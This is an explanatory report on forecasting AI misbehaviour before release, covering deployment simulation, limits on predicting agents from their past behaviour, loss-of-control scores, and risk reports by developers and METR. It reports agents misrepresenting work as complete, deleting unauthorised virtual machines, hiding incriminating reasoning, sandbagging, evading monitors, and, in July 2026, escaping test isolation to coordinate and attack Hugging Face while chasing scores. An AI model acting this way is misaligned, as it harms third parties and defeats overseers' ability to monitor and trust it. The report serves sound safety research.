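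The first row measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, which is different from whether it does so while working. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the separate copy recognised 99.9% of the transcripts as tests, but GPT-5.2's own reasoning showed metagaming in only 1.5%. Recognising a maths exam probably distorts the score very little. Recognition is more worrying in alignment tests, because a model that recognises their purpose can give the answer its developers want.

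The simulation had one advantage in this comparison because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might notice that it didn't write them. OpenAI's safety report on its July models, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), is somewhat reassuring on this point. The strongest of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed very little metagaming when it continued GPT-5.5's conversations, although it showed more than GPT-5.5 on a set of ordinary evaluations. Both findings depend on the model writing down its suspicions.

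### Simulating coding agents

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent that edits files and runs commands. One task can involve hundreds of these actions, and each result depends on the state of the computer at that moment. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could also cause the damage that the forecast is meant to help prevent.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to invent what each tool would have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. To make the invented results realistic, they gave the second model four kinds of help:

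- the original record of the task, so that it could repeat the real result when the agent took the same action;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could safely run commands;
- a searchable collection of past tool results;
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

The team then showed a judge, based on GPT-5.4, pairs of real and simulated continuations and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had alternately improved the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the result was not simply due to a weak judge. Still, GPT-5.4 both ran the tools and judged the result, and it might overlook flaws that another model or a programmer would spot.

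In a more direct check, the team reran GPT-5.4 on simulations of its own coding tasks, and it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real records. The same method predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The results may not carry over to outside customers, because all the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and only from cases where the team had a full copy of the code.

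### WildChat as a public substitute

Researchers outside the company don't have its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to these models in return for permission to publish the conversations without names.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts of misbehaviour rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would show more of a given fault, and were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but would still leave a regulator wrong in about one comparison in three.

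Some errors were also much larger than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although they were at least a year older than the model. But errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults most closely connected with agents, which include lying about tools and misrepresenting work as complete. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, which gave models few chances to misreport a long task.

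Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, which makes it harder to tell a lie from a mistake. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 for misconduct but roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. A reply can sound equally confident whether or not the model was uncertain, and only the reasoning would show the uncertainty.

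Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios to provoke serious misconduct. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Models with more ordinary faults may also be more prone to serious ones, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults too. The second seems at least as likely, and if it is right, the agreement is not evidence that WildChat can predict dangerous behaviour. The other companies' models had no real usage rates to compare with, so the results for those models rank them without showing that any rate is correct.

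### Public reports of incidents

Outsiders can also study reported cases, such as those in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI systems, many of them from the news. A single well-documented case can prove that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, and it often describes the circumstances in more detail than a company's statistics do. But reported cases can't show how often the behaviour occurs, because people don't report the conversations that go well.

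The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = uses × misbehaviour rate × share of cases reported.

Suppose reports of a fault rise from 20 in one quarter to 60 in the next. If use of the system doubled and the share of cases reported rose from 1% to 1.5%, the misbehaviour rate did not change. Companies rarely publish detailed usage figures, and nobody knows what share of cases goes unreported, so an outsider can't tell whether this happened or the rate tripled.

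The share of incidents that gets reported also differs greatly between faults. A user whose files have vanished will notice and may complain in public, but one whose chatbot did a sum in its browser has the right answer and no reason to suspect anything. Even a very common behaviour like calculator hacking could therefore produce no reports. News coverage favours well-known companies and new kinds of failure. Once a fault becomes familiar, journalists may stop covering it, and the count may fall while the behaviour continues.

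Statisticians sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two lists. If one database has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 40 appear in both, then the second contains 40% of the first. If the lists are independent, the second should also contain about 40% of all incidents, so the total is about 200. Cases that no one noticed are missing from both databases. Incident databases also often draw on the same news stories, so they overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low.

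Incident reports are more useful for deciding which faults to look for. An outside researcher could take a fault from an incident database, write grading instructions for it and count how often it appears when a new model continues WildChat conversations. The count would have WildChat's weaknesses, but the researcher would also know how many replies did not have the fault.

### Forecasts in system cards since June 2026

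OpenAI has since used deployment simulation in its system cards. The July card for GPT-5.6 forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from Sol will break the company's rules on harassment. Compared with GPT-5.5, it forecasts a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, a fall of about 40% in harmful replies about mental health, and a fall of about 30% in replies that misrepresent work as complete. The simulation produced no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because an earlier version badly underestimated that behaviour.

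To predict these changes, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. Errors that affect both equally then cancel out. For example, the simulation forecast 36.5 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 63.4. The simulation also underestimated GPT-5.2's rate, giving 37.6 when the observed rate was 56.0. Multiplying GPT-5.2's observed rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54, which is much closer to 63.4. This correction would not fix an error that affects only the new model.

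The card also reports that the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's known rates with a median error of a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misconduct. OpenAI tested many changes without adjusting for the number of tests, and its threshold lets up to one in ten unchanged rates appear to have changed. Some of the predicted changes may therefore be noise.

OpenAI never properly scored its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison with the observed rates infeasible. It promised to prioritize such checks in future system cards. This is a serious gap, because that comparison, the fifth step, distinguishes the method from other pre-release tests. A company that revises its measurements with every model needs to keep the old version of those measurements running long enough to score the old forecast.

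The forecast for coding agents inside OpenAI was partly checked against real use. The simulation suggested that Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI says it saw increases of similar size when it monitored how its own staff used Sol. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, and when Sol couldn't find them, it deleted three others instead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* stresses that Sol overstepped its instructions far more than GPT-5.5, while OpenAI stresses that such actions remained rare. These can both be true, because a low rate can rise a lot and still be low. The agreement is weaker evidence for the forecasting method than it seems, because some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using an early version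 of Sol.

For its next flagship model, Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol. The card also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI's graders use that reasoning to identify misconduct, so some of the drop in flags could come from misconduct that was harder to detect.

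## What past behaviour cannot reveal about new situations

Changes in what users asked caused little error in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, but forecasters often need to predict behaviour in situations that past records hardly cover. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which people have observed a system and those it will encounter.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calculates how much a system's past behaviour can reveal about its choices in a new situation. The paper assumes that the observer has unlimited records of every option and its results. It also assumes that the system understands those results perfectly and always picks the best option according to its internal model. Even under these favourable assumptions, the records are often not enough to determine what the system will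 choose.

### Causal models and interventions

Suppose an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to help as many patients as possible recover. A structural causal model has a rule for each thing that can vary. One rule determines a patient's blood pressure, healthy or unhealthy, from hidden facts such as the patient's fitness. Another determines whether the patient recovers, based on the treatment, the blood pressure and the same hidden facts. The model also includes how common each combination of hidden facts is, so it gives a probability for every result.

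Observing healthy blood pressure is different from causing it. Patients who already have it may recover more often because they are fit, and a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure won't make them fit. An intervention in the model therefore replaces the rule for blood pressure with the value "healthy" and keeps the rule for recovery. More generally, a distribution shift changes the rules for some variables, or the hidden facts that affect them, while the other rules stay the same.

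Bellot and colleagues use one causal model for the world and another, the internal model, for what the system has learned. By a "belief" they mean any probability that follows from the internal model. This definition implies nothing about how the system computes its answers. They call a system grounded if its internal model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision in the observed environment. Grounding is a strong assumption, though it could be roughly true of a system trained by reinforcement learning in that environment.

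### Two internal models that fit the same records

The example in the paper has five equally common types of patient. Nobody can observe which type a patient is.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers on treatment 0 | Recovers on treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | no | yes |
| 2 | unhealthy | no | yes |
| 3 | unhealthy | yes | no |
| 4 | healthy | yes | yes |
| 5 | unhealthy | no | no |

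In the records, 40% of patients recovered on treatment 0 and 60% on treatment 1. Among patients with healthy blood pressure, treatment 0 worked for half and treatment 1 for all. Now the system has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which always makes their blood pressure healthy. A forecaster who relied on the records would expect the system to choose treatment 1.

But the system could have learned either of two internal models. Both match the first table exactly for patients who don't take the second drug. For patients who do, they predict different recoveries:

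| Patient type | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Share recovering | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The two models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already healthy, but different predictions for types 2, 3 and 5, which nobody has ever seen with healthy blood pressure. If the system uses Model A, it chooses treatment 1, because it predicts 80% recovery with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. If it uses Model B, it chooses treatment 0, because it predicts 80% recovery with treatment 0 and 40% with treatment 1. More records of the same kind would not show which model is right, because both models fit all of them.

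In the example, Model A also describes how the disease really works. A system that had learned Model B would have been right about the effects of both treatments so far, but it would now choose the treatment that cures 20% of patients over the one that cures 80%.

### When an observer can rule out a choice

The paper's main theorem shows how much the unseen cases could matter. For a treatment d, let h_d be the share of past cases in which the new condition already held, and s_d the share in which it held and the patient recovered. The other cases, a share of 1 − h_d, give no information about the new condition. All of those patients might recover under it, or none might, so the system's predicted recovery rate can be anything from s_d to s_d + 1 − h_d.

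An observer can rule out a decision d* if some other decision d is better even in the worst case:

s_d − (s_d* + 1 − h_d*) > 0.

If no alternative meets this condition, there are always two internal models that fit all the records, one in which d* is the better choice and one in which it is not. Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. When there are only two possible decisions, the two terms mean the same thing.

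In the medical example, h is 0.4 for both treatments. The predicted recovery rate under the second drug is between 0.4 and 1.0 for treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. The system's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is the difference between these rates, so it is between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Because the preference could be positive or negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

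Suppose blood pressure was already healthy in 90% of past cases on both treatments. On treatment 1, 80% of all patients had healthy blood pressure and recovered, and on treatment 0 only 10% did. The ranges are 0.8 to 0.9 for treatment 1 and 0.1 to 0.2 for treatment 0, so the minimum gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Treatment 1 is better under every internal model that fits the records. If there were also a third treatment with a range of 0.75 to 0.85, the system would be weakly but not strongly predictable, because the observer could still rule out treatment 0 but couldn't tell which of the other two the system would choose.

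This result is of limited use for forecasting because, with records from one environment, an observer can rule out a choice only if the condition that defines the new situation already held in most past cases. Suppose it held in a share h of past cases on each treatment. Even if treatment 1 always worked under that condition and treatment 0 never did, the minimum gap would be h − (1 − h), which is positive only if h is more than one half.

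The full theorem also covers facts that the system can see about each patient, such as whether they have a fast pulse. Let q_d be the share of past cases with both the new condition and a fast pulse, and let s_d now count only the recoveries among those. For patients with a fast pulse, the observer can rule out d* if

s_d / (q_d + 1 − h_d) − (s_d* + 1 − h_d*) / (q_d* + 1 − h_d*) > 0.

In the example with 90% healthy blood pressure, suppose half of those patients have a fast pulse and pulse makes no difference to recovery. The minimum gap falls from 0.6 to about 0.45 (0.40/0.55 − 0.15/0.55), because the remaining 10% of patients might all have a fast pulse once they take the second drug.

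Charles Manski and James Robins used similar worst-case reasoning around 1990 to work out how large or small the effects of treatments could be. Bellot and colleagues apply it to what a system has learned about the world, which may be wrong.

### When the change itself is uncertain

The cases so far assume that the observer and the system both know exactly what will change. When a system moves to another hospital, both may know only that patients' blood pressure will follow a different pattern. Bellot and colleagues prove that in this case past behaviour can't rule out any choice, however clear the records are. The system might interpret the change in any way, so the gap can be anything from −1 to 1.

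Data about the new patients can help, but it may not be enough. In another version of the medical example, the blood-pressure group that includes types 1 and 4 grows from 40% of patients to 90%, and the system learns this figure. For patients in that group, the gap is between about −0.56 and 1, so the observer still can't rule out either treatment. This formula gives a wider range than necessary, so a system may be predictable even when the formula doesn't show it.

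### The system's own view of fairness and harm

A developer might also want to know whether a system's internal model represents its decisions as fair. By one definition, a decision is fair to a person if the result would have been equally good had they belonged to a different group. Suppose a system approves loans, and similar applicants from one group have had an average result of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The records don't show how these applicants would have done as members of another group, so the internal model could put their average result in that case anywhere from 0 to 1. The fairness gap, which is that hypothetical average minus the actual one, could therefore be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3.

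This range always includes zero and is always one unit wide, so behaviour alone can never show that a decision is unfair, or close to fair, according to the internal model. Bellot and colleagues also consider direct discrimination, the effect of changing a person's group while everything else about them stays the same. Behaviour does limit this quantity, but the limits they derive also always include zero, so records from one environment can't prove direct discrimination in the internal model either.

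Harm is different. By a similar definition, a treatment harms a patient who would have done better on the alternative. Bellot and colleagues write in their introduction that nobody can infer a system's view of harm from its behaviour. The exact amount can't be inferred, but one of their theorems sets limits on it. Their printed formula for these limits seems wrong. If both treatments always worked, it would put the harm at 1, although no patient would have done better on the other treatment.

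The correct limits on the share of patients harmed by treatment 0 are 20% and 60%. These patients would recover on treatment 1 but not on treatment 0. Their share is at least the difference between the two recovery rates (60% − 40% = 20%), and it can't exceed treatment 1's recovery rate or treatment 0's failure rate, which are both 60%. In the table of patient types, the true share is 40%, made up of types 1 and 2. From the lower limit, an observer can conclude that a grounded system's internal model has treatment 0 harming at least 20% of patients.

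### Imperfect systems

No real system will have a perfect internal model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that accurate models of the real world are hard to learn because the world is complex and unpredictable, and data are limited. Bellot and colleagues allow for this by letting the internal probabilities differ slightly from the observed ones. When up to a tenth of the probability could be misplaced, the range in the medical example widened to between about −0.55 and 0.88. They estimated these figures by random sampling, which can miss the extremes; the worst possible errors give −0.6 and 0.9. In the example with 90% healthy blood pressure, the minimum gap would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, so the observer could still rule out treatment 0.

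A system might also choose carelessly when two options are almost equally good. The observer then needs the minimum gap to exceed some margin, not just zero. Adding a margin doesn't cover a system that makes different choices from one run to the next, as language models often did in the "Hot Mess" experiments. Suppose a system follows its internal model 95% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two treatments at random. It will choose treatment 0 in 2.5% of cases even if the theorem rules that treatment out. If that choice is dangerous, those may be the cases the forecaster most needs to know about.

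Uncertainty about the system's goal is harder to allow for. The system may have learned to aim for its own measure of health, which only partly matches recovery. Bellot and colleagues assume that this measure counts at least 90% of recovered patients as healthy, which puts a treatment's advantage between −0.64 and 0.82 in the medical example. But the lower limit, 0.9 × s_d − 1, can never be above zero, so it can't rule out a choice whatever the records show. This is because the measure might also count patients who did not recover as healthy. If it also classified at least 90% of those patients correctly, the lower limit in the example with 90% healthy blood pressure would be 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44, and the observer could rule out treatment 0.

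The observer therefore needs evidence about the system's goal, which is hard to get from its choices. A system that picks treatment 0 may be aiming for recoveries but be wrong about the treatment, or it may understand the treatment and be aiming to save money. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem.

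Some systems may follow rules instead of maximising anything. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained never to take certain harmful actions would require different predictions. Such a system could be easier to predict if its rules carried over to new situations. They also warn that their results may be unreliable when feedback matters. A coding agent's commands change the files that its next commands depend on, so the theorem fits single decisions better than long agent tasks.

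### How likely each internal model is

The theorem covers every internal model that fits the records, however likely or unlikely each one is. In the medical example, patients of types 2, 3 and 5 could each recover or not on each treatment once they take the second drug, which gives 64 combinations. Treatment 1 is better in 42 of them, treatment 0 is better in 7, and the two tie in 15. A forecaster who considered all 64 equally likely would therefore expect the system to choose treatment 1, and would put the probability that treatment 0 is better at about 11%.

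The records give no reason to treat the combinations as equally likely. Thorstad rejected a similar assumption about the goals a system might learn, because training makes some ways of generalising much more likely than others. A forecaster may have good reasons to expect Model A, but they must come from knowledge of how such systems learn.

### Records from several environments

Suppose the new patients will take the second drug and also follow a low-salt diet. In ordinary records, 40% of cases on each treatment had both healthy blood pressure and the diet. Cases that had both and also ended in recovery made up 36% of all cases on treatment 1 and 4% on treatment 0. The minimum gap between treatments 1 and 0 is 0.36 − (0.04 + 0.6) = −0.28, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0.

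An earlier trial put every patient on the diet. Blood pressure was healthy in 80% of cases. Patients had healthy blood pressure and recovered in 72% of all cases on treatment 1 and 8% on treatment 0. The minimum gap is now 0.72 − (0.08 + 0.2) = 0.44, which rules out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that an additional environment never widens the range, as long as the system's internal model is also correct there. The observer can take the limit for each treatment from a different environment. Varied records are therefore more useful than a larger number of similar ones.

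Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent able to cope with enough different shifts in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, however it was built or trained. *General agents contain world models* proves a similar result for agents that can achieve a wide range of goals. That proof assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment, and it doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that are partly hidden or involve chance, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) presents related theorems about robust decisions under uncertainty.

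These theorems make it more plausible that capable systems have internal causal models, as Bellot and colleagues assume. They are less helpful for forecasting a particular choice because their premise is that the agent already does well in many situations. If an observer knew that the medical system would choose well for patients on the second drug, they could predict its choice from medical knowledge alone.

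### Evidence beyond past behaviour

No test can include a case in which nobody is testing the system, so the condition "not a test" has h = 0 in the developer's test results. If the system's behaviour depends on whether it is in a test, the gap can be anything from −1 to 1, however many tests the developer runs.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion about evaluation awareness. Passing a finite set of tests shows only that a system belongs to a group of possible systems that would behave identically in those tests. Some of those systems may behave very differently elsewhere. A system could do so without hiding anything, for example if it had learned habits that depend on the format of test questions. He accepts that tests can find faults and measure how well a system follows the rules under test conditions, but argues that establishing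 more would require information beyond the system's inputs and outputs.

Developers can test a system on invented cases, which the theorem does not take into account. For example, they can enter the details of an imaginary patient on the second drug and see which treatment the system picks, much as Williams and colleagues replayed old conversations with new models. The theorem's limits therefore matter most for outsiders who have only past records and for situations that nobody can simulate convincingly. Asking the system what it would do is less reliable because, as Bellot and colleagues note, its answer may not match what it later does.

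Knowing the causal structure would also narrow the range. Suppose the observer knew that, in the system's internal model, no hidden fact affects both blood pressure and recovery. Past patients with healthy blood pressure would then be a fair guide to what the system predicts for patients on the second drug. Its predicted recovery rates would be 100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0, so it would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that the range still narrows if this assumption holds only within certain groups of patients. But a doctor's knowledge of the disease isn't enough to justify the assumption, because the assumption is about what the system has learned.

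Evidence about a system's internal workings might justify predictions about how it will behave in new situations. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, identified internal features that play a causal role in how language models perform tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar kinds of examples, these features were better predictors of whether the models' answers would be correct than features chosen without regard to their causal role.

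This is promising, but predicting whether an answer will be correct is a narrower task than predicting which action an agent will take. For the medical system, a researcher would need to find where it represents blood pressure, set that value to "healthy" and see how the recovery rate it predicts for each treatment changes.

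## Loss of control predicted from its parts, and the incidents of 2026

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside effective human control and people find it hard or impossible to regain it. No complete case has been recorded, and nobody could safely produce one to study. Forecasters therefore split the event into conditions they can assess separately, such as whether a model would pursue a harmful aim, whether it could carry out that aim, and whether anyone would stop it. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several real companies during tests, so forecasters now have incidents to compare their forecasts with.

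### A score built from three conditions

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, took an idea from criminology, that harmful conduct needs motivation, ability and weak control at the same time. Their framework gives a model a score from 0 to 1 on each of three factors:

- **Misaligned motive (M)** is the pursuit of aims that people did not intend. Its five aspects are curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over humans, and sycophancy.
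- **Harm-enabling capability (C)** covers working without human help, cyberattacks, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- **Monitoring evasion (E)** covers awareness of being monitored, sandbagging (hiding an ability), deception, persuasion, and sabotage of the monitor.

The researchers measured these 13 aspects with 29 tasks. To measure self-preservation, for example, they found dilemmas on which a model always gave the same answer, attached a threat to the model's survival to that answer, and counted how often it switched. For sandbagging, they asked the same questions about hazardous knowledge twice, once in what looked like a monitored test and once in what looked like unmonitored use, and measured how much worse the model did in the first. Each factor is the average of its aspects, and the loss-of-control (LoC) score is the product of the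 three factors:

LoC = M × C × E.

Suppose three models have the same average across the factors.

| Model | M | C | E | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.049 |

Model B often pursues aims that nobody gave it, but the monitor nearly always detects this. Model C could evade the monitor but seldom has a reason to. An average would give all three models the same score, but the product gives Model A more than twice the score of either of the others. If better monitoring cut Model A's E from 0.5 to 0.1, its product would fall by 80%, to 0.025, while its average would fall only to 0.37.

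Each factor's score, however, is an ordinary average. A model that always sabotages its monitor but has no other means of evasion gets an E of 0.2, the same as a model that scores 0.2 on all five aspects. The first model seems much more dangerous, because a model needs only one reliable way to get past its monitor.

### Simulated failures in place of real ones

To check the score, Huang and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 cases in contained environments. The cases comprised 20 scenarios, each with 20 versions that differed only in surface details. Five scenarios covered each of four areas: altering the model's own training, attacking competing agents, hiding a second aim, and conspiring with other AI systems. A case counted as a failure if the agent achieved the harmful objective and a monitor, GPT-4.1, did not detect this when it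 reviewed the record afterwards.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between the LoC score and the average failure rate was 0.84. With so few models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. That range is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if the models were unrelated, and five are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers also calculated a separate score for each scenario, using only the three aspects it involved. Across all pairs of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation in failure rates. The scores are therefore better at ranking models than at predicting which situation will make a particular model fail.

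Capability alone would have predicted failures less well. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, which the researchers attribute to a difference in evasion. Most models could tell that someone was monitoring them (average 0.71 for awareness), but far fewer acted on it (averages of 0.21 for sabotage and 0.18 for sandbagging).

The LoC scores ran from 0.06 to 0.17, which Huang and colleagues consider too low to indicate a substantial risk. But the score isn't a probability, and nobody knows what value would be dangerous. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the simulated cases, almost twice the highest LoC score.

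In some of the simulated failures, the agent was also following instructions. In one scenario, the agent's standing instructions tell it to keep a hidden copy of malicious code that it is supposed to delete. An agent that obeys has done something harmful, but it hasn't escaped the control of whoever wrote the instructions. Nobody gave such instructions in the real incidents of 2026.

The strongest evidence for the framework is that changing the parts changed the result, at least for one model in simulation. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B further on its three weakest aspects of motive, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect lowered the rate to 30% alone, and to 22% when combined with the training. They acknowledge that they checked the score only against simulations, because a real loss of control might be visible only once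 it was too late to contain.

### Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6

Developers have made the same kind of forecast in writing, without multiplying scores. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, concerns the chance that Claude Opus 4.6 would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. It rests on four claims:

1. Anthropic's current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across situations.
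2. Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. The model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans would make ambitious harm very difficult with monitoring in place.

From these claims and an account of its safeguards, Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

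The first claim combines two kinds of prediction. One extrapolates from past experience, since people had used Opus 4.5 widely without warning signs and Opus 4.6 was similar in training and ability. Anthropic accepts that this argument wouldn't cover a very different model. The other reasons from how the model was trained. Anthropic considered its training tasks too narrow to reward power-seeking, and had Opus 4.5 rate each one from 0 to 100 for that danger. No task it managed to rate scored above 18. These ratings are weak support, because Opus 4.5 came from much the same training as Opus 4.6 and could share its blind spots.

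Anthropic called its case for ruling out dangerous goals that appear only in certain situations "somewhat weaker", because that case depended on which situations it had tested.

The argument relies on a series of barriers, so its strength depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous goal, a 10% chance that the tests miss it and a 10% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. If these are independent, the combined risk is 0.05%. But a model that can evade the tests may also be good at evading the safeguards. If the safeguards fail half the time when the tests have failed, the combined risk is 0.25%, five times as high.

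In its outside review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. It mainly objected that the tests might not be sensitive enough, partly because of evaluation awareness. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

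In January 2026, before either document existed, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems during a test, and Anthropic didn't discover this until August. METR's statement about public use was still true, but the reassurance was weaker than it looked, because an absence of known incidents is good evidence only if someone has searched the records thoroughly.

### Means, motive and opportunity

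METR also assessed agents that companies use internally. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means (what agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed).

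METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find and remove it. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially "in the coming months". In *Landmark new METR report*, a video recorded on 15 May, Wiblin (2026) put the reassuring part more bluntly, saying that the models were comically bad at key steps and couldn't cause meaningful damage for now.

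The participating companies could redact private information, or withdraw without METR disclosing that they had. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Its favourable findings are therefore less reliable than its unfavourable ones, since a company had little reason to hide favourable findings.

Opportunity is broader than monitoring evasion (E) in the LoC score. A model that is very bad at deceiving monitors would have an E near zero, and therefore an LoC score near zero, even if the company's monitors were off. METR's approach takes the company's own safeguards into account, which turned out to matter in July.

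### Why a system trained on a score should pursue the score

A much older prediction is that training should produce cheating if cheating scores higher than honest work, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Steinhardt's 2022 forecast of reward hacking was a version of this prediction, and researchers already had examples. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one from a decade ago, in which an agent in a boat-racing game repeatedly collected the same targets instead of finishing the race.

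The deduction also implies where cheating should be most common. Let h be the chance that an honest attempt earns the point and c the chance that a cheat does. If a failed cheat costs nothing, cheating pays on average when

c > h.

If an agent could solve a task honestly 90% of the time, a cheat that works 1% of the time isn't worth trying. But that cheat is better than an honest attempt when the task is impossible, and better than giving up if giving up earns nothing. If the scorer gave 0.2 points for correctly reporting that a task was impossible, the agent would score higher on average by reporting it than by cheating.

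In February 2026 Anthropic said the main way it could foresee its models acquiring dangerous goals was by learning to cheat in training, known as reward hacking, and then extending that to other behaviour. It did not consider this a major risk in Opus 4.6, because it had taken measures against reward hacking and saw little increase in it over earlier models. Neither Anthropic nor Steinhardt predicted how extreme an agent's attempts to raise its score would be.

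### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, and it had not applied all the safeguards that protect its public products. The agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

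Early accounts suggested that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Most ran on an internal research model. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

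The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact private information, but the investigators found nothing important missing beyond what they noted. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

#### Pursuit of a score that did not exist

The pattern of cheating fits the deduction well. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have no solution. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group.

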